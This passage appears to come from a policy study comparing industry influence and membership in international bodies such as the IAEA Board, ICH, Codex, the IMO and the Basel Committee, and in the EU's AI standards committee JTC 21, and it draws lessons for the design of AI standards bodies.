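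The same calculation gives the same outcome for every vote in the table. The narrowest results would have been eight to one, in November 2024 and in June and November 2025. Since 2015 Iran has complained that states with advanced technology have a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the Board. That description is largely accurate, but those states' votes did not decide the resolutions against Iran.

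Like the FDA recount, this one assumes that the remaining members would have voted the same way. The United States, Britain, France and Germany wrote the 2026 resolutions and may have persuaded elected members to support them. Designated members also attend year after year, which gives them experience and contacts that elected members, with two-year terms, find harder to build. The recount shows that the designated members' votes were not decisive, but their presence may still have affected the results.

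### Pressure on governors and staff

Some of the strongest claims about the Board concern pressure on its members, not the seats they hold. Tariq Rauf, who joined the Agency in 2002 as head of verification and security policy, complains that most governors come from foreign ministries and bring unrelated quarrels. In *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, Rauf (2024) writes that a government under severe outside pressure recalled and dismissed a chair of the Board because the chair's delegation had abstained on a resolution instead of supporting it. He also says pressure stopped a draft resolution that would have found another state in non-compliance for undeclared nuclear activities. He does not name either state.

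He has more direct knowledge of a third case. When the Board was about to consider a safeguards agreement for a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several ambassadors came to his office and told him their careers would end if they did not vote in favour. His description fits India, whose agreement the Board approved in 2008.

Rauf is one witness with firm views, and his accounts leave out names, so outsiders cannot check them. If he is right, some elected members vote as stronger states wish, and those states have more influence than their number of seats suggests. They could exert the same pressure without designated seats, however, because they apply it in other countries' capitals. Rauf also describes undue pressure on the Director General and the staff. This is potentially more serious, because a biased technical report would mislead every member.

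### Safety standards and the promotion of nuclear power

The Agency's safety work resembles AI standards work more than its inspections do, because it deals with the hazards of a technology. The Director General appoints senior government officials to the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the drafting of the Agency's safety standards. Most of its members come from national nuclear regulators, not from companies. Specialist committees below it prepare the texts with experts nominated by member states, and industry associations can attend those committees as observers. The Board approves the main safety requirements, and the Director General issues the more detailed guides.

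Critics see a conflict of interest in the Agency's mandate. Its Statute directs it both to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to set safety standards. An organisation that wants nuclear power to spread has a reason to play down its dangers. The Agency replies that each government decides whether to use nuclear power, and that its role is to help those that choose nuclear power use it safely. It also keeps safety and nuclear energy in separate departments.

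Two episodes suggest that the Agency's safety assessments have sometimes been too mild. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, its advisory group on nuclear safety put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the group revised its account and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design. In 2007 an Agency review team judged that Japan's nuclear regulator was in practice independent of the government office that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

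Neither episode shows that the promotional mandate caused the error. The first Chernobyl report relied on what Soviet officials told the Agency, and those officials had reasons to blame the operators instead of the design. An agency with no wish to promote nuclear power would have faced the same problem of biased informants. The team in Japan was there at the government's invitation, which may have discouraged harsh criticism. The Agency itself also published the correction to the Chernobyl report.

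A better test would compare the Agency's assessments with those of a body that has the same evidence about the same plants but no promotional role. Without that comparison, the double mandate remains a plausible but unproven source of bias.

### What carries over to AI

If an AI body designated seats for the states most advanced in AI, it would have to decide how to measure advancement, a question the Agency's members never settled. Computing power, leading models and chip production would each favour different states, and governments would probably argue for whichever measure suited them. The Agency's history also suggests that the first holders would be hard to remove, that a rising power could get a seat quickly and that states without the technology might wait decades for more seats. Reviewing each seat after a fixed period would make holders easier to remove, provided that they did not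 make the decision themselves.

The evidence on votes is harder to apply to AI bodies because the Board's members are states. No nuclear company has a seat, so the votes are not evidence of how an employee of an AI developer would behave. A government may defend its companies, but the votes on Iran seem to follow foreign policy more than commercial interest. The Board also judges whether other states have kept their promises, whereas an AI body would more often judge how dangerous a system is.

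The conflict of interest could be sharper in AI. The Board's designated members include the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and the treaty does not require them to accept the full inspections required of other parties. They therefore seldom have to vote on their own conduct. An AI board with seats for the leading states would mostly assess systems built in those states, so its members would often face the conflict of interest that South Korea faced in one case in 2004.

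The Board can also rely on inspectors who take their own samples, although a state can shut them out, as Iran has done. An AI body that depended on developers for its evidence would be closer to the Agency's position after Chernobyl, when the people responsible for the reactor gave the first account of the accident.

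## International boards for medicines, food, shipping and banking

Drug companies' trade associations once held half the seats in the body that writes international rules for testing new medicines. Nuclear companies have no seats on the Board of Governors, so the medicines body's history is a closer guide to AI committees in which developers' employees help write the text.

### Drug companies as co-authors of safety tests

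Six parties founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990: one drug regulator and one industry association each from the United States, the European Community and Japan. Companies that sold in all three markets had to repeat tests on animals and patients because national rules differed. Berman (2011) argues in *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* that the regulators worked with industry, rather than agreeing on common rules among themselves, because they needed its expertise and were short of money, and because the FDA was under political pressure at home over slow approvals. The industry also paid for ICH's secretariat, which an international federation of drug makers provided.

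ICH's most disputed decision concerned cancer tests. Companies normally had to give a new drug to both rats and mice for 18 to 24 months and look for tumours. These long studies matter most for drugs that cause cancer without damaging DNA, because quick laboratory tests miss these drugs. ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (1997) cut the requirement to one long study, usually in rats, plus the company's choice of a much shorter test or a second long study. The best-known short tests use mice genetically altered so that tumours appear within about six months.

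Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, concluded from documents and interviews that ICH had speeded up drug development at the expense of safety standards. They made the same case for toxicology tests more widely in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, arguing that regulators and companies used the promise of innovation to justify looser standards. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, added that all three regions had required the same cancer tests since the late 1970s, so ICH had little to harmonise and could only keep the common standard or change it.

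ICH defended the change with six surveys of data on medicines, some by regulators and others by industry bodies. Regulators had very rarely acted against a drug because of mouse tumours alone. About twice as many drugs caused tumours only in rats as caused them only in mice. Mice also develop liver tumours easily, and these may mean little for people. ICH argued that dropping the second long study would free resources for better ways of finding drugs that endanger humans.

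The consumer group Public Citizen had attacked the draft a year earlier in *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996), which listed 65 substances with clear evidence of cancer in mice but no comparable evidence in rats. The group blamed the proposal on ICH's membership, saying that three of the six members were trade associations "and their influence is clear".

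The two sets of figures are compatible because Public Citizen counted chemicals of all kinds, while ICH's surveys covered medicines. The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret tumours found only in mice. Public Citizen saw them as a warning that a rat study would miss, while ICH thought they were often a false alarm.

The seat rule doesn't explain the decision well either, because regulators with the same seats took different sides. European regulators joined the industry in proposing to drop the long mouse study and test in only one species. The FDA refused, and the two sides compromised on the short test. Abraham and Ballinger infer that the FDA was less captured by industry than its European counterparts. But the Europeans may also have found the science convincing, or wanted to use fewer animals. A body with no industry members could have split the same way and reached the same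 compromise.

### Who checked the new tests

ICH approved the short tests before anyone had shown that they could detect drugs that cause cancer in people. Regulators then let the industry run the programme that checked the tests, which is Abraham and Ballinger's strongest evidence of industry influence. About 30 companies provided the core funding for the programme, which cost $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. The industry-funded International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) hosted it. Academics and officials advised some subcommittees, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry.

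The programme tested 21 substances, of which six cause cancer in humans and 15 do not. Abraham and Ballinger see this ratio as a sign of bias because it gave more attention to false alarms, which cost companies money, than to missed carcinogens, which harm patients. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have chosen different substances. The ratio alone is weak evidence of bias, since most new drugs don't cause cancer and a useful test must correctly identify them as non-carcinogens. The main weakness is that six carcinogens are too few to show how often a test misses one.

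Even so, only 17 of the 32 tests on the six human carcinogens correctly identified the carcinogen. Nine missed it and six gave an unclear result. The tests did much better on substances that don't cause cancer in people, correctly clearing 82% of those that cause it in rodents and all of those that don't. The British government's expert committee on carcinogenicity concluded that none of the new mouse tests could replace the long one, but American and European regulators accepted them.

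Companies favoured the test that seldom indicated that a drug could cause cancer. One type of altered mouse gave positive results for 60% of the drugs that companies tested with it and submitted to the FDA, and companies rarely chose it. Another, the p53 mouse, became the most widely used. By the mid-2000s it had given negative results for all five drugs submitted to the European regulator and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 had tested positive both in rats and in laboratory tests for DNA damage, so the mouse test was probably missing carcinogens.

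Regulators responded by asking for 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. The long studies used 50. If a drug causes tumours in 10% of animals that would otherwise have none, the chance of at least one tumour is 79% in a group of 15, 93% in a group of 25 and 99.5% in a group of 50. A committee can therefore make a drug look safer by choosing a smaller sample, and few outsiders would notice.

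Officials and companies describe this history as regulators learning from experience. Abraham and Ballinger reply that the warnings were available early and that regulators acted only when their reputation was at stake. Both accounts fit the slow correction, partly because evidence from use took time to build up. The FDA had reviewed only 24 completed tests by 2003. But the learning account does not explain why regulators gave the industry every seat on the steering committee. Control of that committee is better evidence of capture than the associations' seats in ICH, although this evidence concerns carcinogens missed in tests, not cancers in patients.

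### Medicines after industry lost its vote

ICH later changed its rules, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that in 2012 ICH decided that only regulators would chair its expert working groups. The three regulators could also start work on a topic without the industry's support if they all agreed.

In 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law, the International Council for Harmonisation, with an assembly of all its members. In *ICH Reform*, Lindström-Gommers (2016), who chaired that assembly, lists the aims of the reform, which included a clearer separation between regulators and the industry they regulate. Each member has one vote when consensus fails, but industry members cannot vote on adopting guidelines. Membership fees were meant to make the ICH less dependent on industry money.

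Industry experts still sit in the ICH working groups that draft its texts. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), all members, including industry, should reach consensus on the technical text before the regulators adopt it as a draft. The European industry association EFPIA still lists among its rights two permanent representatives on the management committee, which recommends topics for ICH to take up. The industry's share of ICH's seats has probably fallen. ICH had grown to 25 members by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), and most of the newcomers listed in the anniversary publication are regulators.

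Testing requirements loosened further after the industry lost its vote in 2015. ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals S1B(R1)* (2022) allows companies to skip the two-year rat study as well if other evidence already gives a clear enough answer. The comparison with the earlier loosening is limited because the revision began in 2012, industry experts helped to write it, and knowledge of how drugs cause tumours had improved in the meantime. Still, regulators alone adopted the final text, so the industry's vote cannot have been necessary for reducing animal tests.

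The research behind the revision also compares how companies and regulators judge the same evidence. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) covers 45 drugs. Before each rat study ended, the company predicted the result and stated whether the study was worth doing. Regulators from up to five agencies then judged the same file without knowing which company had sent it.

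| Judgement before the rat study's result | Companies | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely to cause tumours in humans, so the study adds nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertain, so the study is likely to be useful | 11 | 18 |
| Likely to cause tumours in rats but not in humans, so the study adds nothing | 14 | 12 |
| Unlikely to cause tumours in either, so the study adds nothing | 17 | 12 |

Companies thus placed 31 of the 45 drugs in the two reassuring groups. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of these cases, but all the regulators agreed in only 12. ICH's working group based its estimate on those 12, concluding that companies could avoid about 27% of rat studies. If it had relied on the companies' judgement, the estimate would have been 69%.

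Regulators and the companies also interpreted the finished studies differently. Regulators found eight of the 45 results unclear, but the companies reported seven of those eight as negative.

This is unusually direct evidence that a panel of company scientists would have judged the danger lower. Their salaries may not be the reason, because they also knew their own drugs better. The regulators were also sometimes wrong to be reassured. They had placed one heart drug in the safest group, but the rat study then found cancers of the uterus at about twice the exposure expected in patients.

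Bourcier and colleagues were mostly regulators defending their own approach. The industry members of the working group did not join the regulators' discussions of individual drugs, because the data belonged to competing companies, but they helped decide what would count as success. For an AI body, the most useful part of the design may be the blind comparison, in which developers and independent assessors judge the same system and record their answers before the outcome is known.

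### One changed vote on a food limit

The UN's food and health agencies jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. Member states vote, and industry groups can attend as observers. Countries can set their own rules, but national measures based on Codex standards are presumed lawful under World Trade Organization agreements.

In July 2012 the Commission voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat. A separate committee of independent experts had assessed the drug's safety. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney (UN News, 2012). The Commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The EU was on the losing side, and the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine*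 (2012) gives the same totals for and against.

Abstentions aside, there were 136 votes, and 69 is the smallest possible majority of 136. Very small changes would have stopped the limits.

| Change | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 67 | Adopted |
| One supporter votes against | 68 | 68 | No majority |
| Two supporters vote against | 67 | 69 | Rejected |
| Two supporters stay away | 67 | 67 | No majority |
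| Two abstainers vote against | 69 | 69 | No majority |
| Three abstainers vote against | 69 | 70 | Rejected |

The first change explains why *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), reproduced by 3tres3, called the margin a single vote. The statement puts the Commission's membership at 185, so about 42 members took no part. Three of them could have defeated the limits by voting against. Attendance at the Rome meeting mattered as much as the rule on who may vote, and poorer countries usually find it harder to send delegates.

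Neither side treated the Codex vote on ractopamine as a purely scientific question. Exporting countries had sought a standard for years because it would help them challenge import bans at the World Trade Organization, according to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*. The limit they won for muscle was stricter than American limits, which were three times as high for beef and five times as high for pork, so they evidently cared more about having a standard than about its level. The EU had prohibited growth promoters and imports of meat from treated animals since 1996, so a lower limit would probably not have satisfied it. China, India and Russia also opposed the standard.

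The two camps also disagreed about procedure. In USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the US delegation presented the session's results as a success for science and for established Codex procedures. The EU objected that a global standard needed consensus. At the previous year's session, where member states argued over the same limits, the EU had said that a group set up to find a compromise had not always been neutral or open (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). In *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012), IFAH, the veterinary drug industry's federation, welcomed the decision to vote.

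The result of a yes-or-no vote on a fixed text depends more on who votes than it does in the median voter model, because one state can decide whether there is a limit at all. The vote count therefore proves that different voters could have changed the result, but not that a different Commission would have estimated the danger differently, because the expert committee had finished its assessment before the vote. States were deciding whether to accept the estimated risk, with trade interests on both sides. Some also doubted the estimate. The European Food Safety Authority had concluded in 2009 that the small study of human volunteers used for the estimate was not an adequate basis for a safe dose.

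### Two panels on glyphosate

In a rare case, two international expert panels judged the same substance, the weedkiller glyphosate, about a year apart. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. In May 2016 a joint meeting on pesticide residues, convened by the UN's food and health agencies, found it unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet.

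Much of the difference comes from whether a panel assesses hazard or risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Risk also depends on how much of it people are exposed to and how likely that exposure is to harm them. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in animals given 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while people eat 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A hazard panel may correctly call the chemical a carcinogen while a risk panel correctly calls the food safe, because people's exposure is 100,000 times lower. Two AI panels could differ in the same way if one assessed whether a model can help someone build a weapon and the other assessed how likely that is with safeguards in place.

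| | IARC, 2015 | Joint meeting on pesticide residues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 scientists, mainly from universities and public institutes | Scientists chosen by the two UN agencies, many with experience of pesticide regulation |
| Conflict rules | Members declare interests; people with relevant ties may advise or observe but not take part in the classification | Members declare interests and the agencies decide whether they may take part |
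| Evidence | Published or publicly available studies | Published studies and companies' unpublished studies |
| Question | Can it cause cancer? | Do residues in food pose a risk? |

The panels differed in all four respects, so comparing their conclusions cannot isolate the effect of membership. Much of the difference between those conclusions is explained by the different questions the panels addressed. The 2016 meeting did not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, and that finding is compatible with some hazard.

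They do not explain everything, however. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's expert committee also considered only the hazard, and decided that the evidence did not justify classing glyphosate as a carcinogen. Unlike IARC, it could use companies' unpublished studies, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Admitting such studies gives a panel more data, which may include relevant results it would otherwise miss, but makes it depend on the manufacturer for that data.

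Critics found conflicts of interest on both sides. In May 2016 the Guardian reported that the chair of the joint meeting held a senior post at the European branch of ILSI, the institute that had hosted the drug industry's mouse tests. It also reported that ILSI had accepted money from Monsanto, the maker of the best-known glyphosate product. Soon after advising IARC's group, an outside specialist became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. These ties raise legitimate doubts, but neither person decided the outcome alone.

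Members' disciplines may matter more than these individual ties. Toxicologists who work with regulators are used to standardised company studies and give them a lot of weight. Academic cancer researchers may give more weight to published studies of exposed farm workers. If so, whoever chooses the members also influences which evidence the panel trusts. The different questions and evidence rules are still the better-supported explanation, because they are written down and would push the conclusions in the direction observed. Giving both groups the same files and the same question would help measure the effect of membership.

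### Company staff in shipping delegations

Only states are members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, but each state chooses its own delegation and can include company representatives. InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in *Corporate capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations.

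Counting votes by state would miss company staff who serve on national delegations. Counting those staff could easily exaggerate their influence, because a delegate may only advise and the government may have settled its position at home. States with large shipping industries might also oppose costly rules whoever represents them.

The Marshall Islands came close to providing a test, because different people spoke for the same state. A private company in Virginia runs the country's ship registry, one of the largest in the world, and the company's staff often represented the country at the IMO. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came in person to call for a limit on greenhouse gas emissions from ships, which his low-lying country had an obvious reason to want. The New York Times reported in 2021 that he had to insist on taking the country's seat from the company's representative.

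The episode suggests that who fills a seat can change what a state asks for. It shows less about the IMO's decisions, since the committee did not adopt his proposal at that meeting. The change also followed a minister's decision to intervene, so a new government policy might have produced it whoever represented the state. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that company staff held state seats and could speak for states whose interests differed from the company's. If an AI body barred developers from membership but let states choose their delegates freely, developers' staff could still sit as state delegates.

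### Banks without seats in Basel

The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are central banks and supervisors, not the banks they oversee. They decide by consensus, and national governments turn the Committee's standards into law. The standards set how much of a bank's lending must be funded by shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. In 2004 the Committee's second set of standards, Basel II, allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A bank whose model showed a lower risk could hold less capital.

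Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that large international banks captured this process. They had early access to the supervisors, close personal contacts and better information than anyone else, so they could shape the proposals before smaller banks or other groups could respond. In his account, the rules favoured the large banks at the expense of their competitors and financial stability.

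Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied lobbying over the same standards and reached a more cautious conclusion. The banks had extensive access to the Committee, but this did not reliably bring influence. Supervisors accepted some of the banks' requests, rejected others, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

Lall and Young may disagree partly because they measure success differently. Lall's argument depends more on who gained from the standards, and Young's on how the Committee responded to lobbying during the process. Suppose banks make ten requests and the Committee rejects eight, but the two it grants reduce the capital banks must hold by a fifth. Someone who traces each request would conclude that the Committee usually resists banks, while someone who looks at the final amount of capital would conclude that it yielded to them.

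Neither kind of evidence fully distinguishes pressure from agreement. Many supervisors believed that the banks' models measured risk better than the crude categories of the earlier standards. They may have adopted the models for that reason, or because years of working with the banks had made the banks' view seem normal. The first explanation is an honest mistake, while the second is close to the civil servant's case in the invented AI committee, where capture needs no financial tie. Young's evidence makes complete capture unlikely, but the banks may still have strongly influenced the choice that mattered most.

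After the financial crisis of 2008 the Committee tightened its standards. In 2017 it also limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce the capital they need, by requiring that their risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standard method. Banks had no seats on the Committee either when it decided to trust their models or when it restricted them. The ban on industry members therefore did not prevent the Committee from trusting the models, and it cannot explain why the Committee later restricted them.

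## Membership of AI standards committees and what insiders report

Companies that build AI can put their own employees on the committees that write AI standards, whereas banks have no seats on the Basel Committee. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of these people. The available evidence comes from a campaign group's search of LinkedIn, a few national membership lists, interviews, and a questionnaire whose figures have not been released outside the committee. These sources are much better evidence of who takes part than of what effect the participants have.

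### The route through a national body

To join JTC 21 or SC 42, an engineer must first join her country's standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, where her employer usually pays a membership fee. The European Commission calls this the national delegation principle. The national body runs a mirror committee, which follows the work of the European or international committee and decides the country's position on it. From the mirror committee, the engineer can ask to join a working group.

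She may therefore help write a draft and then sit on the mirror committee that decides how her country will vote on it. The head of the national delegation must present the mirror committee's position, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. But an anonymous JTC 21 expert told the group that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

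According to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, a company may join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Suppose a company has one employee on each of 12 mirror committees of 20 active members. Each employee is one voice in 20, and the others can outargue her. But if the company wrote the first draft, its employee knows the text best on every committee. All 12 committees may then rely on the company's explanation before their countries vote for the draft. If they do, the votes are not 12 separate judgements, and their agreement is weak evidence, as in the jury theorem with shared errors.

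Insiders have described colleagues from the same company representing different countries. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Dornier recalled an expert from one company defending a comment by a colleague who represented a different country. Neither said how often this happens. Some sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. In JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly.

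The Commission seems to have hoped that national delegations would limit foreign companies' influence. Companies can join ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, directly. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

Civil society has a separate route, through four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups. EU law gives them the right to take part with EU funding but without a vote, so they need allies on the national mirror committees to influence votes. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the group had urged civil society organisations to get active at national level before a ballot on the planned trustworthiness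 standard. However, eight of the 14 member states that responded to the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work.

### How many members work for companies

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other users' posts or conference biographies described as members. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

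More than half of the company employees worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American corporations. That is 9% of the 143 people identified, the same share as civil society. The group found four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM, two of Amazon, at least one of Google, and four of the Chinese company Huawei. It named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Industry had a majority among the people identified, but the largest AI developers did not. The group bases its stronger claim, that "Big Tech" dominates the committee, on its interviews.

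Countries hold the votes, so the membership of their national mirror committees matters at least as much as that of the committee where they vote. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of three mirror committees from published lists, and also cited a 2004 study of ISO committees in general.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 people identified | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
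| French AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK AI committee, 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2% (two people) |
| Dutch AI committee, 52 members | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |
| ISO committees of all kinds, 2004 | About half, including consultancies | Under 10% | 3% |

These lists probably understate the influence of the most active members. An officer on one national AI committee told the group that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write. A company with one seat out of 100 has 1% of the membership, but 20% of the drafting team if its employee is one of the five. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations.

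Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. However, consultants sell their knowledge of standards and benefit from advertising it, while civil servants gain little by doing so. The share of consultancies in the count may therefore be too high.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people identified, the combined share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 67.5%, depending on who the other 57 were. But the Commission acknowledged the main finding that industry was still the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of standards, which it said are highly technical and need industry's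 input. It added that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety laws.

By contrast, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later, in February 2026, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. The Commission's reply contains no percentages or response rate, and the Commission said it held no official statistics on the interests that members represent.

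The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory's list has an industry majority only if consultants count as industry. If they count as independents, as they may have in the questionnaire, companies make up 38% of the list and everyone else 62%. The questionnaire's results could also be skewed, since people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to complete a questionnaire about it. The committee could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the figures with consultants as a separate group.

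The membership may also have changed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reports that more than 100 people attended the plenary meeting of February 2024 (2024 issue) and that about 200 from 22 countries registered for the one in November 2025 (2025 issue). The 2025 issue also describes the task group's survey of members' interests, experience and available time, but gives no results. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the task group had earlier planned to propose indicators that working groups could use to track their own inclusiveness.

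Less is known about SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Sources who knew both committees said JTC 21 was more diverse and described the international level as almost exclusively Big Tech. This is their impression, since no one has published a count.

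### Time, money and the first draft

Mélanie Gornet, a researcher at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, interviewed JTC 21 experts for her doctorate in law. She reports in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025) that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because they can afford to. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part.

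Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously, who described the same problem in more detail. Most experts pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering her members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that large companies typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

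ITU also reports that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while Big Tech staff attend "up to 80 hours a week". That figure is believable only as the combined time of several employees.

The EU pays part of civil society's costs. According to the Commission, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These sums cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery, and ETUC's would pay for only a handful of staff. The Commission's own evaluation concluded that EU funding offsets most of the costs of taking part. The complaints could still be valid, because a grant can cover what an organisation spends and still leave it with one expert facing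 a company's team of four.

The funded organisations do more than attend meetings, however. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. SBS leads Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, so someone from a small-business organisation is the first to judge whether that group has reached consensus. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Dornier was less sure about the national votes that would follow.

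Writing the first draft may be the largest advantage that money buys. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says a project often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less they have to change. Members can still amend the text, but they spend their limited time on what it already covers, so a hazard missing from the company's policy comes up only if someone thinks of it.

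Interviews about government policy suggest a similar pattern. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned information management. The experts described lawmaking and government agencies, where companies have no seats, so the study does not show how influence works inside a standards committee.

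All these interviews may overrepresent people who are frustrated or who campaign on the subject, because they have more reason to talk than people who find the process satisfactory. Corporate Europe Observatory was already critical of industry lobbying and quotes no company employee who defends the process. The accounts of scarce time and money are still credible, because both the committee's chair and a university researcher's interviews support them. The claim that companies use their advantage to weaken standards has less support.

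Gornet offers another explanation for weak standards, which is that standards organisations avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and so end up repeating ethics charters. Engineers writing about fundamental rights for the first time, under pressure to deliver quickly, may produce vague text even if no one lobbies for it. A committee with more civil society members could have the same difficulty.

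### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it had no documents showing the affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She pointed out that the standards would involve broad choices about safety and fundamental rights, and that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

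The Commission replied that the EU had not yet cited any of the AI standards, so the Court's rulings on public access did not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that publishing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The committee's internal platform records only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed her.

Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. But the fuller version in the Commission's reply applies this ban only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. The Commission rejected rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because such rules would exclude every employee of an AI provider and deprive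 the committee of expertise it needs. But the complaint also asked the committee to publish experts' employers and consultants' clients, which would exclude nobody.

In April 2026 Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive. She wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues remained, especially whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations. She asked for a meeting before mid-June. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, though she cannot force it to comply (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

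### Deadlines and a postponed list of risks

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. At the plenary in November 2025, its officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical experts. They also supported recent decisions by the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC to speed up the work. A new calendar would set strict time limits for working groups to deal with comments on their drafts.

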